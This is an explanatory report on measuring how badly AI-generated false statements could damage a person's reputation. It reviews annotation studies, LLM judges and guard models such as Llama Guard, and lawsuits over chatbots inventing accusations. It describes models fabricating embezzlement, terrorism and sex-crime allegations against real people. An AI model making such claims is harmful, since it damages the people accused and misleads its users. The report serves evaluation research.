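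The main limitation is that the experiment used tweets written by people, most of them insults or opinions about politicians and groups. By contrast, a false biographical claim such as "Marrant left the firm after an internal inquiry" contains no rude words or opinions, and its damage depends on what readers infer. The experiment suggests that trained people can agree on whether a post is disparaging, but it provides almost no evidence about false biographical claims and none about grading them.

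### What people consider severe

Researchers have studied degrees of harm more directly in work on harmful online content. For *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 52 people and asked each to arrange 20 categories of content from most to least severe. Forty were experts, mostly in content moderation, and twelve were ordinary social media users. The categories included harassment, hate speech and scams, but not defamation. The researchers asked participants to explain each choice because they wanted to know what made one harm seem worse than another.

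One of the four types of harm that emerged was "relational harm", which covers damage to a person's reputation or to their personal, professional and community relationships. Participants often described it as a consequence of something else, such as the stigma someone may face at work after their intimate images appear online without consent.

Personal experience affected the rankings. A former deputy sheriff put pornography first because she associated it with violence. A woman who belonged to groups for mothers of addicts ranked selling hard drugs as highly severe, whereas a moderation engineer put it at the bottom, reasoning that buyers choose the risk. Twenty-two of the 52 participants mentioned such experiences, although they also tried to set their own feelings aside. Similar experiences will probably influence annotators who grade a false claim of addiction or adultery.

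Participants also disagreed about what should count. Of the 31 who discussed intent, 18 thought a harmless intention could matter more than the effect, mainly for mild content, and 13 prioritized the effect, mainly for serious content. Participants generally thought harm to more people was worse, but differed on whether harm in private was worse than harm in public. The illustrative scheme leaves intent and audience out of the severity level, which should prevent some of these disagreements if annotators follow the instruction.

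Legality had little influence on how severe participants considered content. Even those with legal expertise didn't judge severity by it, and most regarded marijuana as fairly harmless despite its legal status. Annotators may likewise rate some false accusations of crime as mild and some of lawful conduct as grave. The illustrative scheme allows for this.

Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam about the severity of 66 types of content. Each person rated a random 33 of them. For each type, participants wrote down how much they would fine the poster and how much Facebook should spend to remove the content immediately. They also rated how upsetting it was on a five-point scale.

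No two countries produced the same ranking. The correlations between countries' rankings ranged from about 0.63, for Egypt and Vietnam, to 0.89, for India and the Philippines. Countries agreed most about the content at the top and bottom of the rankings and least about the content in the middle. Clickbait ranked last or second to last in every country, but the positions of sexualised images of minors and of depictions of self-injury each varied by 45 places.

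This pattern is partly arithmetic, because content can come close to the top or bottom of an overall ranking only if most countries put it there, while content that some countries rank high and others low ends up in the middle. Severity levels for false statements will probably show the same pattern. Annotators should mostly agree on how to rate a wrong graduation year or an invented murder conviction, but they could rate a false bankruptcy, affair or reprimand anywhere from moderate to grave.

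The answers Jiang and colleagues got also depended on how they asked the question. A short scale keeps raters from showing how much worse the worst cases are. On the five-point scale, American participants' average for the worst content, images of child exploitation, was 1.9 times their average for clickbait. When they could write any amount of money instead, the ratio was almost 15.

The calculation behind the 15 doesn't support using it as a weight, because it changes the ratios between answers. To compare people who had entered very different sums, Jiang and colleagues subtracted each person's lowest answer and rescaled the rest to a common maximum. For example, someone who would fine the mildest post $100 and the worst $200 ends up with 0 and 550,000. The survey is therefore better evidence that severity rises steeply near the top than of how large the rise is.

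Participants in both projects judged how bad content is in general, including for those who see it and for society. An annotator of false statements has to predict the harm to one person, so the participants' rankings are little help in deciding whether a false claim of an affair is worse than a false claim of bankruptcy.

### What lawyers and the public consider defamatory

*Defamation and the Moral Community* (Baker, 2008) is much more directly about reputation. Baker worked on an Australian project that aimed to compare the law's assumptions about the public with what members of the public said. The project surveyed 3,000 randomly chosen people by telephone, held eight focus groups, and interviewed judges, lawyers and journalists in four states.

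Australian courts, like English ones at the time, usually imagined how "ordinary reasonable people" would react to a statement instead of asking actual readers whether they thought less of the claimant. Baker points out that this phrase could mean most people or only people who meet some standard of good sense, and that the two groups may react differently.

Courts have also disagreed about how many people must think less of the claimant. In a 1982 case, a judge of Australia's High Court referred to standards "common to society generally", which suggests a majority or average view. Some months later, a New South Wales court considered whether it could be defamatory to say that a doctor performed lawful abortions. One judge thought it was enough if an "appreciable and reputable section of the community" would disapprove, even if others admired the doctor. Most of the judges and lawyers in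 the interviews preferred the majority approach, but a substantial number preferred that judge's approach.

Annotators would face the same choice. Suppose one in five of Marrant's clients would leave if they believed she'd had an affair. An annotator who imagines the typical client would choose "moderate", because that client would stay. An annotator who imagines all her clients would expect some to leave and choose "serious", because losing a client is enough for that level. The two annotators could agree completely about how people would behave and still give different labels, so the instructions have to specify whether to consider the typical client or all of them.

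Baker's main conclusion is that the law consistently overestimates harm to reputation. He attributes this largely to the "third-person effect", the tendency to believe that a message influences other people more than oneself. For example, a rumour may not lower someone's own opinion of a neighbour, but they may assume it lowers everyone else's. If judges, lawyers and jurors all reason this way, a statement can count as defamatory even though few people would think less of the person it describes. According to its publisher, Baker's book *Defamation Law and Social Attitudes* reports surveys of over 4,000 people and reaches a similar conclusion.

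The third-person effect is a serious problem for severity levels because annotators are told to predict how others would respond. Annotators who all show the effect could agree closely and still be wrong in the same direction. Agreement statistics such as kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation would not detect this error, since they only compare annotators with one another.

A study could ask each annotator whether they would treat the person differently and whether most people would. If nearly everyone answers no to the first question and yes to the second, the prediction about most people is suspect. But the first answer may also be wrong, because people may not admit to a stranger on the telephone that they would avoid a colleague with HIV, and some may not know until it happens. Baker's argument is strongest if respondents describe their own reactions accurately, which is hardest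 to assume for illness and sexual conduct.

### Ways to improve agreement

Training should help when annotators misunderstand a rule. The illustrative scheme gives "Marrant stole from her client" the same strength as a conviction, which few people would guess. Examples and practice can teach such rules quickly. Schmidtová and colleagues found that only three of the 64 evaluations reported training their annotators and only seven reported a pilot study, so many teams may have missed easy improvements.

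Training can also produce agreement without improving the labels. If a trainer says that a false claim of an affair is always moderately damaging, annotators will repeat that rating, and kappa will rise even if the trainer is wrong. One precaution is to teach annotators the rules about implied claims, strength and audience, but not how much stigma attaches to particular illnesses or conduct. An evaluator can then test agreement on accusations that didn't appear in the training examples.

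The German results don't isolate the effect of training. Students and crowd workers used the same manual, and the students' better performance may have come from greater care or education. The two groups also labelled partly different tweets. The results are a reason to check anonymous crowd workers before using them, but they don't show that an afternoon of practice would enable students to label as well as lawyers.

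Splitting the decision into yes-or-no questions makes it easier to see where disagreement arises. Zufall and colleagues could tell that their lawyers differed most about abusive criticism, which a single label of "punishable" would have hidden. The severity levels in the illustrative scheme lend themselves to similar questions:

- Would some people think less of the person?
- Would the person probably lose a job or a client?
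- Would they probably lose a home or a close relationship?
- Would they probably be unable to return to their occupation?

An evaluator could derive the level from the answers. If two annotators disagree about an invented reprimand, their answers might show that both expect Marrant to lose a client, but only one expects her to be barred from accountancy. They could then resolve the disagreement by checking the rules of her professional body.

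However, errors can accumulate, as they did in the German procedure. Annotators should therefore answer all four questions for every discrediting claim instead of stopping at the first "no". The questions also need fixed definitions of words such as "probably", or annotators will disagree about the answers just as they did about the level.

Asking annotators to compare statements avoids differences in how strictly they use a rating scale. In best-worst scaling, an annotator sees a small set of statements, often four, and picks the most and least damaging. With four statements, those two choices determine the order within five of the six pairs. For example, if an annotator picks a claim of embezzlement as most damaging and a claim about a parking fine as least damaging, only the order of the other two statements remains unknown. After annotators judge many overlapping sets, each statement's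 score can be the share of its appearances in which they picked it as most damaging, minus the share in which they picked it as least damaging.

Schmidtová and colleagues cite an earlier survey that recommended this method for judging hallucinations, but note that it discussed only three human evaluations, all from before large language models. The method's advantage for reputational harm is therefore plausible but unproven. The method also ranks statements without showing where one level of harm ends and the next begins. If all four statements are trivial, the annotator still has to choose one as the most damaging, and that choice doesn't show that the statement belongs at the lowest level. A designer could include a few reference statements with agreed levels to anchor the scores.

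Comparisons don't remove disagreements about values. Someone who thinks adultery is worse than fraud will say so in either format.

### Error, uncertainty and different norms

When annotators disagree, an evaluator should first check whether one of them made a mistake. Someone who reads "witness in an embezzlement trial" as "defendant" has misread the text, and will usually correct the label when shown the sentence again. Giving annotators some of the same statements a few weeks later, without their earlier answers, shows how often they disagree with themselves. Two annotators can't be expected to agree with each other more often than each agrees with their own earlier labels.

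Other disagreements are about facts that nobody has checked. Whether a false claim that Marrant was convicted of fraud would end his or her career depends on licensing rules and employers' habits. Annotators can read carefully, share the same values and still make different forecasts. Majority voting is a weak solution because two people who guess badly can outvote someone who knows the profession. A survey of employers or advice from an accountant would be better.

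Differing norms may explain the disagreement when annotators stand by their answers and split along group lines. If annotators in one country rate a false claim that someone had an abortion as grave and those in another rate it as slight, both groups may be predicting correctly for the places they know. Norms can also change over time, as when New York's courts reversed their view of false statements about sexual orientation within three decades. When norms differ, a statement has no single correct severity level until the evaluator specifies an audience.

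Group differences alone don't prove that norms are the cause, because translation, differences in what annotators know, or a few unusual participants could also produce them. Jiang and colleagues don't explain the differences they found between countries, and they warn against attributing them to cultural stereotypes. With only a handful of annotators from each country, a pattern may also be due to chance.

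Keeping every label preserves information that a majority vote would destroy. Suppose ten annotators grade two statements:

| Invented statement | Slight | Moderate | Serious | Grave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marrant had an affair with a client's husband | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Marrant lost a client's files | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

On a scale of 1 to 4, the statements about the lost files and the affair both average 2.5. But annotators differ by at most one level on the lost files, while four call the affair slight and four call it grave. An evaluator should look for the reason for this split before averaging the labels for the affair, since annotators may disagree because they assumed different audiences.

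An evaluator can also reflect this disagreement in the score by calculating each model's total separately from each annotator's labels and reporting how often one model comes out ahead. In the comparison at a weight of 15, B wins if an annotator labels both of A's disputed errors severe, and A wins if the annotator labels either of them minor. If A wins with six annotators in ten, the result is close, which a single pair of totals would hide.

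Such a count still gives a misreading the same weight as an opinion, so evaluators should correct clear mistakes first and record the corrections. They also have to decide who belongs on the panel. Ten annotators from one city may agree closely because they share local prejudices. Adding people from elsewhere could lower kappa but make the labels more representative of the people who might read the statement.

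## Can an automatic classifier apply the labels?

Grading errors by hand is expensive. Fact-checking alone could cost about $120,000 for a test large enough to measure rare severe errors. Software could do some of this work. The main candidates are LLM judges (language models prompted to label or score another model's output) and guard models such as Llama Guard.

Nobody appears to have tested a classifier on the whole set of labels, but researchers have tested software on tasks that resemble some of the steps. The steps need different information, and only some of that information is in the response itself.

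| Step | Information needed | A sensible division of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the claim | The response | Software does it, and people check some whole responses |
| Identify the person | The response, the prompt and any namesakes | Software does it, and people check the accusations |
| Establish falsity | Records outside the response | Software finds the records, and people decide |
| Choose the category and the stated strength | Mostly the response | Software does it |
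| Record the supported strength | Records outside the response | People do it |
| Grade severity | The claim, the person's circumstances and local attitudes | Software picks out likely severe claims, and people grade them |

Small error rates add up over several steps. If a classifier gets each of five steps right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all five right for only 77% of claims.

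### Finding the claim and the person

Language models have split biographies into claims since 2023, when Min and colleagues used InstructGPT for a first draft of the split. But the illustrative scheme keeps all the details of one accusation together, so a prompt would need worked examples of this rule.

Implied claims are harder to extract. If a splitter takes the sentence "Marrant's name appears eleven times in the embezzlement judgment" literally, it returns a true and harmless statement, and later steps can't recover the implied accusation. Checking the list of extracted claims won't reveal the omission either, so people should read some complete responses.

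Software can find names easily, but it may not detect that two people share one, and a private person may not appear in a model's training data. Monperrus, who has no known namesakes, avoided the problem of shared names by using himself as the subject. An evaluator of other people's biographies could have software search for namesakes and send a human checker any accusation against a person who has one.

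### Judging whether the claim is false

A classifier cannot tell from the wording alone whether "A court convicted Marrant of embezzling from a client" is true. It needs either the relevant facts from its training data or a record to check, and for a private person it may have neither.

Judge models do much better when someone tells them which claims are false. Monperrus compiled a single list of the errors in the biographies that 29 models wrote about him. He gave five judge models each biography and the list, and asked which of the listed falsehoods the biography contained. In the table, precision is the share of a judge's matches that were correct, and recall is the share of the known falsehoods that it found.

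| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The results for Gemini 3 Pro are consistent with 77 correct matches out of 88 and one wrong match. They measure the model's reading comprehension rather than its knowledge of Monperrus. When it wrote a biography of him, the same model made four false claims, including an invented research post at McGill University. GPT-4o mini made no false claims in its biography but was the worst judge.

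As Monperrus points out, a judge working from a list can't detect a new falsehood. The falsehoods he describes also concern his career, awards and interests, not crimes or misconduct. The method would still suit complaints. If Marrant told a developer that its model keeps calling her an embezzler, a judge could search thousands of new responses for that claim, including paraphrases that a keyword search would miss.

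Guard models normally have no such list. In the 2025 model card for *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta warns that some hazards, such as defamation, "may require factual, up-to-date knowledge to be evaluated fully". It recommends more complex systems for uses highly sensitive to these hazards. Meta's 2024 card for *Llama Guard 3 8B* contains almost the same warning. Defamation is difficult to classify because the category covers only false statements, and the guard model sees only the conversation.

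On Meta's own English test, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. In seven other languages, it caught only 43% and wrongly flagged 3%. The English figures are equally weighted averages across 13 hazard categories, and neither model card gives a figure for defamation alone. The average could be good even if the classifier did poorly on defamation, because identifying a defamatory statement can require outside evidence, such as a court record, that isn't needed to recognise bomb-making instructions.

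The averages also depend heavily on the test. In 2024 Meta reported an F1 of 0.94 for Llama Guard 3 on English responses. The 2025 model card compares Llama Guard 3 with its successor on an in-house test, and its figures imply an F1 of about 0.53 for Llama Guard 3. The later test may be harder or may average the categories differently. Neither number measures how often Llama Guard recognises a false accusation.

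A test on real incidents gave similar results. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed over 700 reported incidents and collected 68 conversations in which a chatbot had caused trouble for the organisation that deployed it. GPT-4o drafted a corrected version of each conversation, which the researchers edited. They then ran ten moderation systems and three general-purpose language models on both sets. The table gives some of the results.

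| System | Harmful conversations flagged (of 68) | Corrected conversations flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

(The "false positive rate" in the paper divides false alarms by all flags instead of by all safe conversations, so the counts are a better guide.)

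Misinformation was the most common hazard, at over a third of the incidents. Le Jeune and colleagues explain that moderation systems miss it because they have no access to the truth. In one of the conversations, Meta's BlenderBot falsely called the Dutch politician Marietje Schaake a terrorist. The published results don't separate accusations from other failures, so we can't tell from them which systems would have caught this one.

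The general-purpose models look much better than the specialised systems, but they may have had an advantage. Their prompt listed hazard categories that the researchers had derived from the same incidents. The incidents had also been in the news, so a model could have learned about some of the false claims in training. It would have no such help with an accusation against Marrant. Le Jeune and colleagues warn against using such a small collection as a quantitative benchmark.

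A search tool would help a judge check claims about public figures. For a private person, the search may return nothing, and the judge then has to decide whether no record exists or the search missed it. Software is probably most useful for collecting the documents and quoting the relevant lines. A person can then mark the claim true, false or unresolved.

### Choosing the category

The category is the easiest label to automate because it depends mainly on what the text alleges. "Embezzled" indicates crime and "spent a year in hospital with schizophrenia" indicates illness, whether or not the allegation is true. A classifier can also identify the stated strength of an accusation from words such as "charged" and "suspected", but it can't determine the supported strength from the response alone, because that depends on what really happened.

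Some claims need more context, such as the person's occupation, and euphemisms or local slang can hide an accusation. Current language models can probably handle most of these cases, but this expectation is based on their general ability rather than on results for these categories. The classifiers that Zufall and colleagues trained in 2019 are too old to show how well current models would do. An existing guard model would need new training because its crime categories don't cover accusations.

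Software can choose the category without knowing whether a claim is true, so an evaluator can classify claims before fact-checking them. Suppose a test produces 10,000 claims and 600 of them would discredit somebody. People then need to fact-check only those 600, plus a random sample of the others if the evaluator also wants an unweighted error rate. The illustrative scheme checks falsity first, which makes sense for human annotators who already have the records open but wastes effort when claims take much less time to classify than to research.

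The 600 claims are not errors yet, since some of them may be true.

### Grading severity

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) is the largest test of LLM judges as severity graders. Its 10,000 questions, all written by a language model, cover eight subjects, including biology, law and finance, at five levels of difficulty. Wang gave the questions to 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and had LLM judges score each answer from 0 to 4 in half-point steps.

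| Score | Meaning | Example from the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct | None needed |
| 1 | Minor imprecision | A wrong middle name |
| 2 | Moderate error | The wrong country for a person's origin |
| 3 | Major error | The wrong person credited with an event |
| 4 | Major fabrication | An invented court case |

This scale measures how wrong or invented an answer is, not how much it would harm someone's reputation. Marrant's invented childhood in Lima could score close to 4, while the false report that she was a defendant might score only 2 or 2.5. The study is therefore evidence about whether judges can apply an ordered scale consistently, and only indirectly about reputational harm.

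#### Agreement between judges

Two judges, neither of them the model under test, scored each answer with the reference answer in front of them. If their scores were within one point of each other, the final score was the average. Otherwise a third judge scored the answer and the median counted. For comparison, three human experts scored 519 answers from 15 of the models without knowing which model had written them or what the judges had said. The intraclass correlations were:

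| Raters | One rater | Several raters averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.66 | 0.85 (three) |
| LLM judges | 0.37 | 0.55 (two) |

Averaging more raters raises the correlation, but it would take about ten LLM judges to reach the three experts' 0.85. Ten judges might still be cheaper than three people, but averaging removes only the mistakes that differ from judge to judge. If all ten wrongly score cautious answers as bad, their average will be wrong too.

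The comparison probably also makes the experts look more consistent than they are. Wang chose the 519 answers from five bands of severity, so their severity varied more than it would in a random sample, and the intraclass correlation rises when items vary more. The second judge also often failed to return a score, especially for answers from small models. Only 95 of the 4,000 answers from Phi-3.5-mini, for example, received two scores.

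The judges put answers in roughly the same order as people did. The rank correlation between each expert and the judges was 0.77 to 0.80, which is good enough for picking out answers that deserve a closer look.

#### Errors that aren't there

The judges were less reliable about the level itself. An expert reviewed 340 answers that the judges had scored 2.0, 20 from each of 17 models. Only 48% deserved the score, while 18.5% were debatable and 33.5% were "overcalls", answers that a person would have scored 0 or 0.5. Wang gives an overcall rate of 13.7% for the human raters.

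In the clearest overcalls, judges marked down correct answers that were heavily qualified, used a synonym for the expected word, left out a minor detail or rounded a number. Marking down qualified answers is the most worrying of these for accusations. A model that wrote "Marrant gave evidence at the trial, and the available records do not suggest that she was accused of anything" would be doing what most evaluators want, but its caution might make it score worse than a blunt answer.

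Overcalling could distort comparisons between models, although Wang argues that it doesn't because it isn't model-specific. The overcall rate ranged from 15% to 55% across models. With only 20 answers per model, part of that range is chance, but if even half of it is real, a model could look worse than its rivals because of its style.

#### Rankings that depend on the scale

The main result uses a slope from earthquake statistics. If N(m) is the number of errors that score m or higher, then

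log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm

Each extra point of severity cuts the number of errors to a tenth if the slope b is 1, and to about a third if it is 0.5, so a lower slope should mean that a larger share of the errors are severe. Wang compared all 210 pairs of models to find those with error rates within five percentage points of each other but slopes whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Using the judges' scores, Wang found 31 such pairs.

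The pair of models that Wang highlights gives weak support for the slope. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got about 59% of the questions wrong, and DeepSeek had a much lower slope (0.66 against 1.12). Yet on the judges' scores, each would make about 4,260 errors of 3 or higher per million answers. Ministral would make more errors of 2.5 or higher, about 18,300 against 11,000. The slopes probably differ because the method uses a separate starting point for each model. In the full results, it fits DeepSeek's slope to every error from 0.5 up, and Ministral's only to errors from 2.5 up.

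The starting point can reverse a conclusion. When the method chooses the starting point, the slope falls as models get larger, which Wang interprets as a higher proportion of severe errors. The slope instead rises with size if every model starts at 0.5. The two models with the most errors rated 3 or higher were also among the smallest.

Simple counts are a better reason to look beyond the error rate. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B had similar error rates, 61% and 59%, but Llama made three times as many errors rated 3 or higher. In 58 pairs of models with similar error rates, the counts of these errors differed by more than chance would explain. The counts still come from the judges, so some of the differences may reflect overcalling.

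When Wang merged the nine scores into seven, the ranking of models by slope correlated with the original ranking at only 0.43, and with five levels the correlation fell to 0.16. Wang concludes that evaluators must keep all nine scores. But in a pilot, human scoring could reliably distinguish only six of the nine, and both the human rater and the judges used the half-points from 0.5 to 3.5 less often. A ranking that depends on distinctions people seldom make is probably too fragile to use. An evaluator with four severity levels should report how many errors fall in each and leave out the slope.

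Wang also reports that the number of pairs rises from 31 to 85 with human scores. This claim needs checking because it rests on human scoring of 186,521 answers, which would take about 3,100 hours at one minute each, even if only one person scored each answer. Wang refers readers to an appendix for this work, but the results there come from LLM judges. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and 31 is the safer figure until the human scores are clearly explained.

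Experts classified 39% of the high-severity errors as fabrications and none of the low-severity ones. Some of that difference was bound to appear, because only fabrications can receive the scale's top two scores.

#### Agreement with oneself

A high agreement figure may come from a single rater. *HALAS*, the study of invented text in speech transcripts, had GPT-4o mini grade each invention as minor, moderate or severe five times, and used the most common grade as the label. The kappa was above 0.79, but it measures only how well the model's grades agreed with each other, and a model can give the same wrong grade every time.

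Human annotators in *HALAS* marked which words the speech systems had invented, with a kappa of 0.87 between the first two annotators, but they didn't grade severity. The study therefore can't show whether a person would have agreed with GPT-4o mini's grades.

In a separate test in the same study, the researchers gave GPT-4o mini the correct transcript and asked it to detect inventions by one speech system. It found 63% of them, but only 30% of its detections were right. Detecting an invention and grading one are different tasks, and newer models may do both better. Still, the model graded consistently but did poorly at a closely related task, which is a reason for caution. Repeating a prompt is a worthwhile check on random variation, and an evaluator should report the result as "consistency", separately from agreement with people.

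### When severe errors are rare

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose a model makes 10,000 claims about people, of which 100 are false and severe. Suppose also that a classifier flags 90% of the severe cases (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the others (its specificity). It correctly flags 90 claims and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900, so about 15% of its 585 flags are correct.

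| Sensitivity | Specificity | Severe cases found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 90% | 99% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 69% | 89% | 69 | 1,089 | 6% |

The last row uses Llama Guard 4's English averages, which may be better or worse than its results on defamation.

In Wang's pilot, an expert scored 100 answers that the judges had also scored. At a threshold of 2.5, the judges' specificity was 91% and their sensitivity was 100%, but only 18% of their flags were right. These percentages are consistent with 11 flagged answers, two of which the expert considered severe. The 100% sensitivity is therefore based on only two cases, and even a classifier that catches a fifth of severe errors would sometimes catch both.

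#### Correcting the rate

In the example, the classifier flags 5.85% of the claims, almost six times the true rate of 1%. An evaluator who knows the sensitivity and specificity can correct this. If p is the true rate, the flagged share is

flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 ÷ 0.85 = 1%. The correction recovers the rate but doesn't identify which 90 of the 585 flagged claims are severe.

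The correction also requires a very precise estimate of specificity. Suppose the true rate is 1% and the specificity is 95%. If the evaluator thinks the specificity is 96%, the corrected rate comes out at 2.2%, more than twice the true rate. If the evaluator thinks it is 94%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero, which is impossible. Checking 1,000 harmless claims by hand would give the specificity to within about 1.4 percentage points, which isn't precise enough when the true rate is this low.

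The classifier's error rates may also differ between models, which would distort comparisons. Suppose a second model also makes severe errors at a rate of 1%, but writes in a more hedged style that lowers the classifier's specificity to 93%. The classifier would flag 783 of its claims and 585 of the first model's. The second model would look a third worse although the two are equally harmful. An evaluator therefore has to measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each model.

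The same applies to more common errors. On OpenAI's chart of responses with a "major" incorrect claim, o3 and GPT-4o were only 1.4 percentage points apart. Both rates were just over 20%, so an automatic grader would produce that gap by itself if its false alarm rate were about 1.8 points higher on o3's answers.

### Combining software with human review

For severe errors, having people review every flagged claim is more reliable than using the correction. In the example, they would check 585 claims instead of 10,000 and find 90 of the 100 severe ones. They would also know which claims these were, so they could assign severity levels and investigate what went wrong.

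Since people remove the false alarms, the evaluator can accept more of them to make the classifier more sensitive. Llama Guard 3, for example, gives a probability that a text is unsafe, and the user chooses the threshold. Suppose a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 99% and cut specificity to 85%. Reviewers would check 1,584 claims, but the classifier would miss one severe case instead of ten.

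Reviewing only the flagged claims can't reveal what the classifier missed, so people should also check a random sample of the unflagged ones. At the original threshold, 9,415 claims are unflagged, and ten of them are severe. A sample of 500 would have about a 58% chance of containing none of the ten. An evaluator who found none could conclude only that the unflagged claims probably include at most 55 severe cases, which would put the total across all claims between 90 and 145.

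The evaluator can get a more precise estimate for the same effort by sampling mainly from the unflagged claims that the classifier rated as discrediting but mild, since these probably include most of the missed cases. If there are 1,500 such claims and they include all ten missed cases, a random 500 would contain about three of the ten. Each one found would represent three missed cases, because the reviewers checked one claim in three. The evaluator would still need a smaller sample of the remaining 7,915 unflagged claims, in case the classifier missed an implied accusation altogether.

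Reviewers shouldn't know which claims the classifier flagged. Someone who sees a warning next to "Marrant left the firm after an internal inquiry" may look harder for a damaging meaning than someone who sees only the sentence. Mixing flagged and unflagged claims in one unmarked list prevents this. The evaluator can also use the same review to calculate the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, after weighting each sampled unflagged claim by the number of unflagged claims it represents.

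## Do the labels track the harm people suffer?

Annotators could agree on every severity level, and software could reproduce their labels perfectly, while the levels still failed to match what happens to people. In the illustrative scheme, a level forecasts the damage a false statement would do if people believed it. The damage it actually does depends on its audience too. Roughly,

damage done = number of readers × share who believe the statement × average damage per believer

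The severity level covers only the last term of the formula. A grave accusation does no damage if its only reader rejects it. The formula is crude, because one employer's opinion can matter more than those of fifty strangers, and readers pass stories on. Still, it helps explain why the harm described in lawsuits over serious accusations varies so much.

### Three lawsuits

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl pasted parts of a gun-rights group's legal complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. When he then gave it a link to the complaint, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't read documents online. After he tried repeatedly, it produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from the group.

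A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's report of the judgment, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). The first was that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the statement as describing actual facts, which is the test under Georgia law. ChatGPT had told him that it had no internet access and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date, and OpenAI's terms warned of errors. Riehl worked out within an hour and a half that the accusation was false.

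The second ground was that Walters hadn't shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that releasing a chatbot known to make things up was negligent in itself, but the court said that this argument would make OpenAI liable no matter how careful it had been. As a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, but he couldn't.

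The third ground, damages, bears most directly on severity levels. Walters argued that the law should presume harm because the statement accused him of a crime. But he had admitted at his deposition that it had not harmed him, and the court held that this admission rebutted any presumption. Like a severity level, the legal category supplied a default estimate of harm, which the court set aside because it had better evidence.

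The ruling doesn't show that "grave" was the wrong label. If Riehl had believed the summary and published it, listeners and sponsors might have deserted Walters. The finding on fault has no bearing on harm. In a review of the case that Inforrm published a year later, Tedone expects that a claimant with the same facts would struggle to meet England's serious harm test. She also expects that as people come to trust AI output more, courts will find it harder to assume that readers discount it.

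*Murray v. Alphabet* involves almost the opposite situation. Murray, a Utah man, says that Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, invented sex-crime allegations against him that appeared nowhere else. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* quotes his complaint, whose claims no court has tested. Murray says that strangers confronted him in shops and petrol stations, that his partner's family questioned him, and that he lost clients and contracts and may go bankrupt.

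One incident in the complaint shows how a search summary could reach people who never saw it. Murray had hired people to clean his home. He says their mother heard about the accusations, stopped them from coming, and admitted calling him a sex offender around town before he could explain. If this is true, a count of the people who saw the AI Overview would understate the audience. Murray also says many people who listened to his explanation believed Google instead. The case moved to federal court in 2026, and no court appears to have ruled on whether any of this happened.

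In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the activist Robby Starbuck is suing over 22 outputs from August to October 2025. They include accusations of rape and sexual assault, an invented criminal record, and four statements that he was involved in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google does not contend that the statements are true. Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026. At that stage a Delaware court accepts the claimant's factual allegations and asks only whether he could conceivably win, so she did not find that the statements harmed him.

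Starbuck says that two people, whom he doesn't name, approached him about things Google's AI had told them. One asked whether the assault allegations were real, and the other appeared to believe that he had taken part in the riot. He also alleges that the false statements reached 2,843,917 users, a number that came from the chatbot. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on a system he accused of constantly making things up. Adams let the number stand because it was possible, but an evaluator measuring audience size should ignore it unless Google's records support it.

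The ruling is also weak evidence about reputation because Starbuck didn't need to show that anyone thought less of him. Delaware law doesn't require proof that a recipient believed the statement. Google argued that Tennessee law applied and required him to plead damage, but Adams replied that his alleged emotional distress was enough even under Tennessee law. Starbuck describes fearing an attack on himself or his family, which is a serious harm, but the illustrative severity level leaves distress out. There appears to be no later ruling in the case.

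| | *Walters* | *Murray* | *Starbuck* |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | Accused of embezzlement | Sex-crime allegations | Sexual assault, a criminal record, involvement in a riot and others |
| People who received it | One journalist | Family, clients and strangers, some of them second-hand (alleged) | Two unnamed people, his children, colleagues and others (alleged) |
| Did they believe it? | No | Many did (alleged) | One apparently did (alleged) |
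| Harm to the person | None, by his own admission | Lost clients, damaged relationships (alleged) | Fear and distress (alleged) |
| Outcome | Judgment for OpenAI | No ruling on the facts | Dismissal refused, no ruling on the facts |

Murray's case differs from Walters's in the accusation, but also in the size of the audience, whether people believed the claim and how well they knew the person accused. The table therefore doesn't show that sex-crime allegations do more damage than embezzlement allegations.

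### What lawsuits leave out

Lawsuits can show how a false statement could lead to harm. Murray's complaint describes a local rumour. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* recounts the case of Wolf River Electric, a solar company that says customers left after seeing a false AI statement that Minnesota's attorney general was suing it. After reading these complaints, a designer who had imagined only employers as readers might add neighbours and customers to the annotators' instructions.

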